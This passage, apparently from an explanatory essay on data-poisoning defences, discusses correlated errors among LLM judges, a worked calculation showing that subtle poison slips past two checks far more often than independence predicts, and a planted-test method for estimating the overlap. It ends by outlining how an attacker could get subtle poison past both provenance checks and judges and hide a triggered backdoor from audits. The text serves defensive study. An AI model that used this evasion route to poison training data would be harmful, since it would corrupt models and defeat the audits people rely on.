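Two judges from the same model family are unlikely to make independent errors. They usually learn from much of the same text, their developers train them towards similar standards, and one may have learned from the other's answers. If one judge wrongly passes a document because of this shared training, the other probably will too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. When a judge and the model it was grading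 made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct.

Choosing a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, another type of automatic judge. The judges' labels matched one another more closely than they matched the human labels. Even at high effort, the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Combining the two kinds of judge helped only slightly.

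Even checks with nothing in common can miss the same documents, because some poison is harder to catch by any method. Suppose 90% of the poisoned documents are crude and each of two checks misses 12% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each check misses 92%. Each check then misses 20% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both checks miss 9.8% of the poisoned documents, more than twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall. Most of the documents missed by both are subtle. An attacker who wrote only subtle poison would get 85% of it past both checks.

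A developer can estimate how much the two checks' errors overlap by planting 1,000 poisoned test documents and counting how many pass both. If each check misses 200 and the errors are independent, about 40 should pass both. A count of 120 would imply a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. The estimate holds only for the kinds of poison the developer thought to plant.

A provenance record and an LLM judge fail for different reasons, so they should miss fewer of the same examples than two LLM judges would. The record can expose text that an insider inserted, even if it looks harmless, and the judge can flag an openly harmful page whose origin is genuine. But an attacker who publishes subtle text on a public website gets past both. If the attacker also hides the resulting behaviour behind a trigger, an audit of the trained model is much less likely to find it.
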